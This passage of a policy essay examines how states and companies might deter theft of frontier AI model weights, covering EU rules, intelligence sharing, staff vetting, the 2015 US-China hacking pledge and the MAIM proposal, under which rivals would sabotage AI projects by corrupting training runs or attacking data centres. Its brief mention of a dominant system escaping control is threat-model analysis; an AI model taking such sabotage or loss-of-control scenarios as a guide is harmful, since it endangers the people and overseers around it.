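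European rules are stronger here. Under the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, developers should report stolen weights even if no one has been harmed. They should also specify which attackers their defences are meant to stop. The list must include insiders and criminals, but developers have some room to decide how far to prepare for states. The code exempts models weaker than one that anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing them. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it still have a general duty under the AI Act to protect their models adequately.

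No theft of a frontier model has come to light through these laws, but they are too new for that to mean much. Companies can also report only the thefts they notice.

### Warnings and vetting

The White House has committed to sharing intelligence on Chinese distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Warnings could help a lot, since Google caught Ding only after a tip. But agencies have to protect their sources, and many AI company employees lack the clearance to read secret warnings.

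Privacy promises to customers and legal limits also stop companies from pooling live data with one another. CNAS points out that a distiller can spread its queries across a developer's own service and several cloud providers, so that each sees only a fragment. A government could help by clarifying what companies may lawfully share. Just Security regards sharing as a defence, not a deterrent, since the thief loses nothing when an attempt fails.

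Government vetting of staff would give companies access to records that a private background check can't reach. In the United States, however, a company can normally get clearances only for people who work on classified contracts. Vetting has a mixed record. British security officials cleared Klaus Fuchs several times, and Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes spied while holding US clearances. Vetting is better at catching people with a hidden past than people whose loyalties change after they are hired.

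### The 2015 pledge

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. Their commitment is the closest precedent for an agreement not to steal AI models.

Detected intrusions did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number under way each month had dropped from dozens to fewer than ten, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and American action such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014.

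Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into an American company the day after the announcement. Over the next three weeks it saw attempts on seven technology and drug companies, probably for commercial gain. By late 2018 American officials were publicly saying that China had broken its promise, which China denied.

The data can't show for certain whether the pledge reduced theft. Security companies see only their own customers' networks and count only the intrusions they detect, so a shift to fewer, more skilful hackers would look like a drop in theft. It is also hard to tell from a break-in whether the thief meant to help a company or an army. The pledge probably reduced the volume of theft for a year or two, partly because of the threat of sanctions.

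A pledge like the one the United States and China made in 2015 would be weaker for AI. That pledge did not cover spying for national security, an exception the United States had insisted on when it defended its hacking of Huawei. A frontier model is valuable to both companies and intelligence services, so a state could steal one for its hackers without breaking such a promise. An agreement would have to cover theft of weights for any purpose, and both sides would have to give up stealing that they may want to do.

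### Threats of retaliation and sabotage

The most obvious way to deter theft is to threaten to steal the rival's weights and code in return. This threat is weak when it comes from the country in the lead, because its rival has less worth stealing, and weaker still when the rival's companies publish their weights.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a more drastic deterrent based on the threat of sabotage. They argue that no major power could accept a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI, because the rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it controlled a vastly superior system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore spy on the project and sabotage it before it succeeded.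 They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) treats theft more as an early step that states should expect from one another than as a crime to punish. The threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing ahead but not from stealing, though a state that used a stolen model to seek dominance itself would face the same threat.

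Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work like nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM calls for attacking first to stop research. That is closer to bombing a country's nuclear programme before it has a bomb, and doing so to a nuclear-armed power could start a war. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that a state could not easily tell when a rival had come too close to AI dominance, or be sure that sabotage would work.

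Sabotage has had modest results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. An AI developer with backup copies could recover from a ruined training run in weeks, and it would keep its insights even if it lost a data centre. Better algorithms also let smaller projects, which are easier to hide, train strong models.

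Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits, and that a state will hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely enough. That is a fair answer to the complaint about vague limits, but it is less convincing on whether sabotage would delay a rival for long. The threat of a few weeks' delay may not deter a government that believes it could achieve dominance.

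Spying can also reassure the country doing it. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more Soviet territory, American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The two countries later promised in their 1972 arms treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites. A government that could see its rival's secret AI project was ordinary would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project.

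However, a satellite can't steal the missiles it photographs, while an intruder who can read a developer's test results may be close to reaching its weights. A company that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network can't tell whether the service came to check on the model or to copy it, and will have to assume theft.
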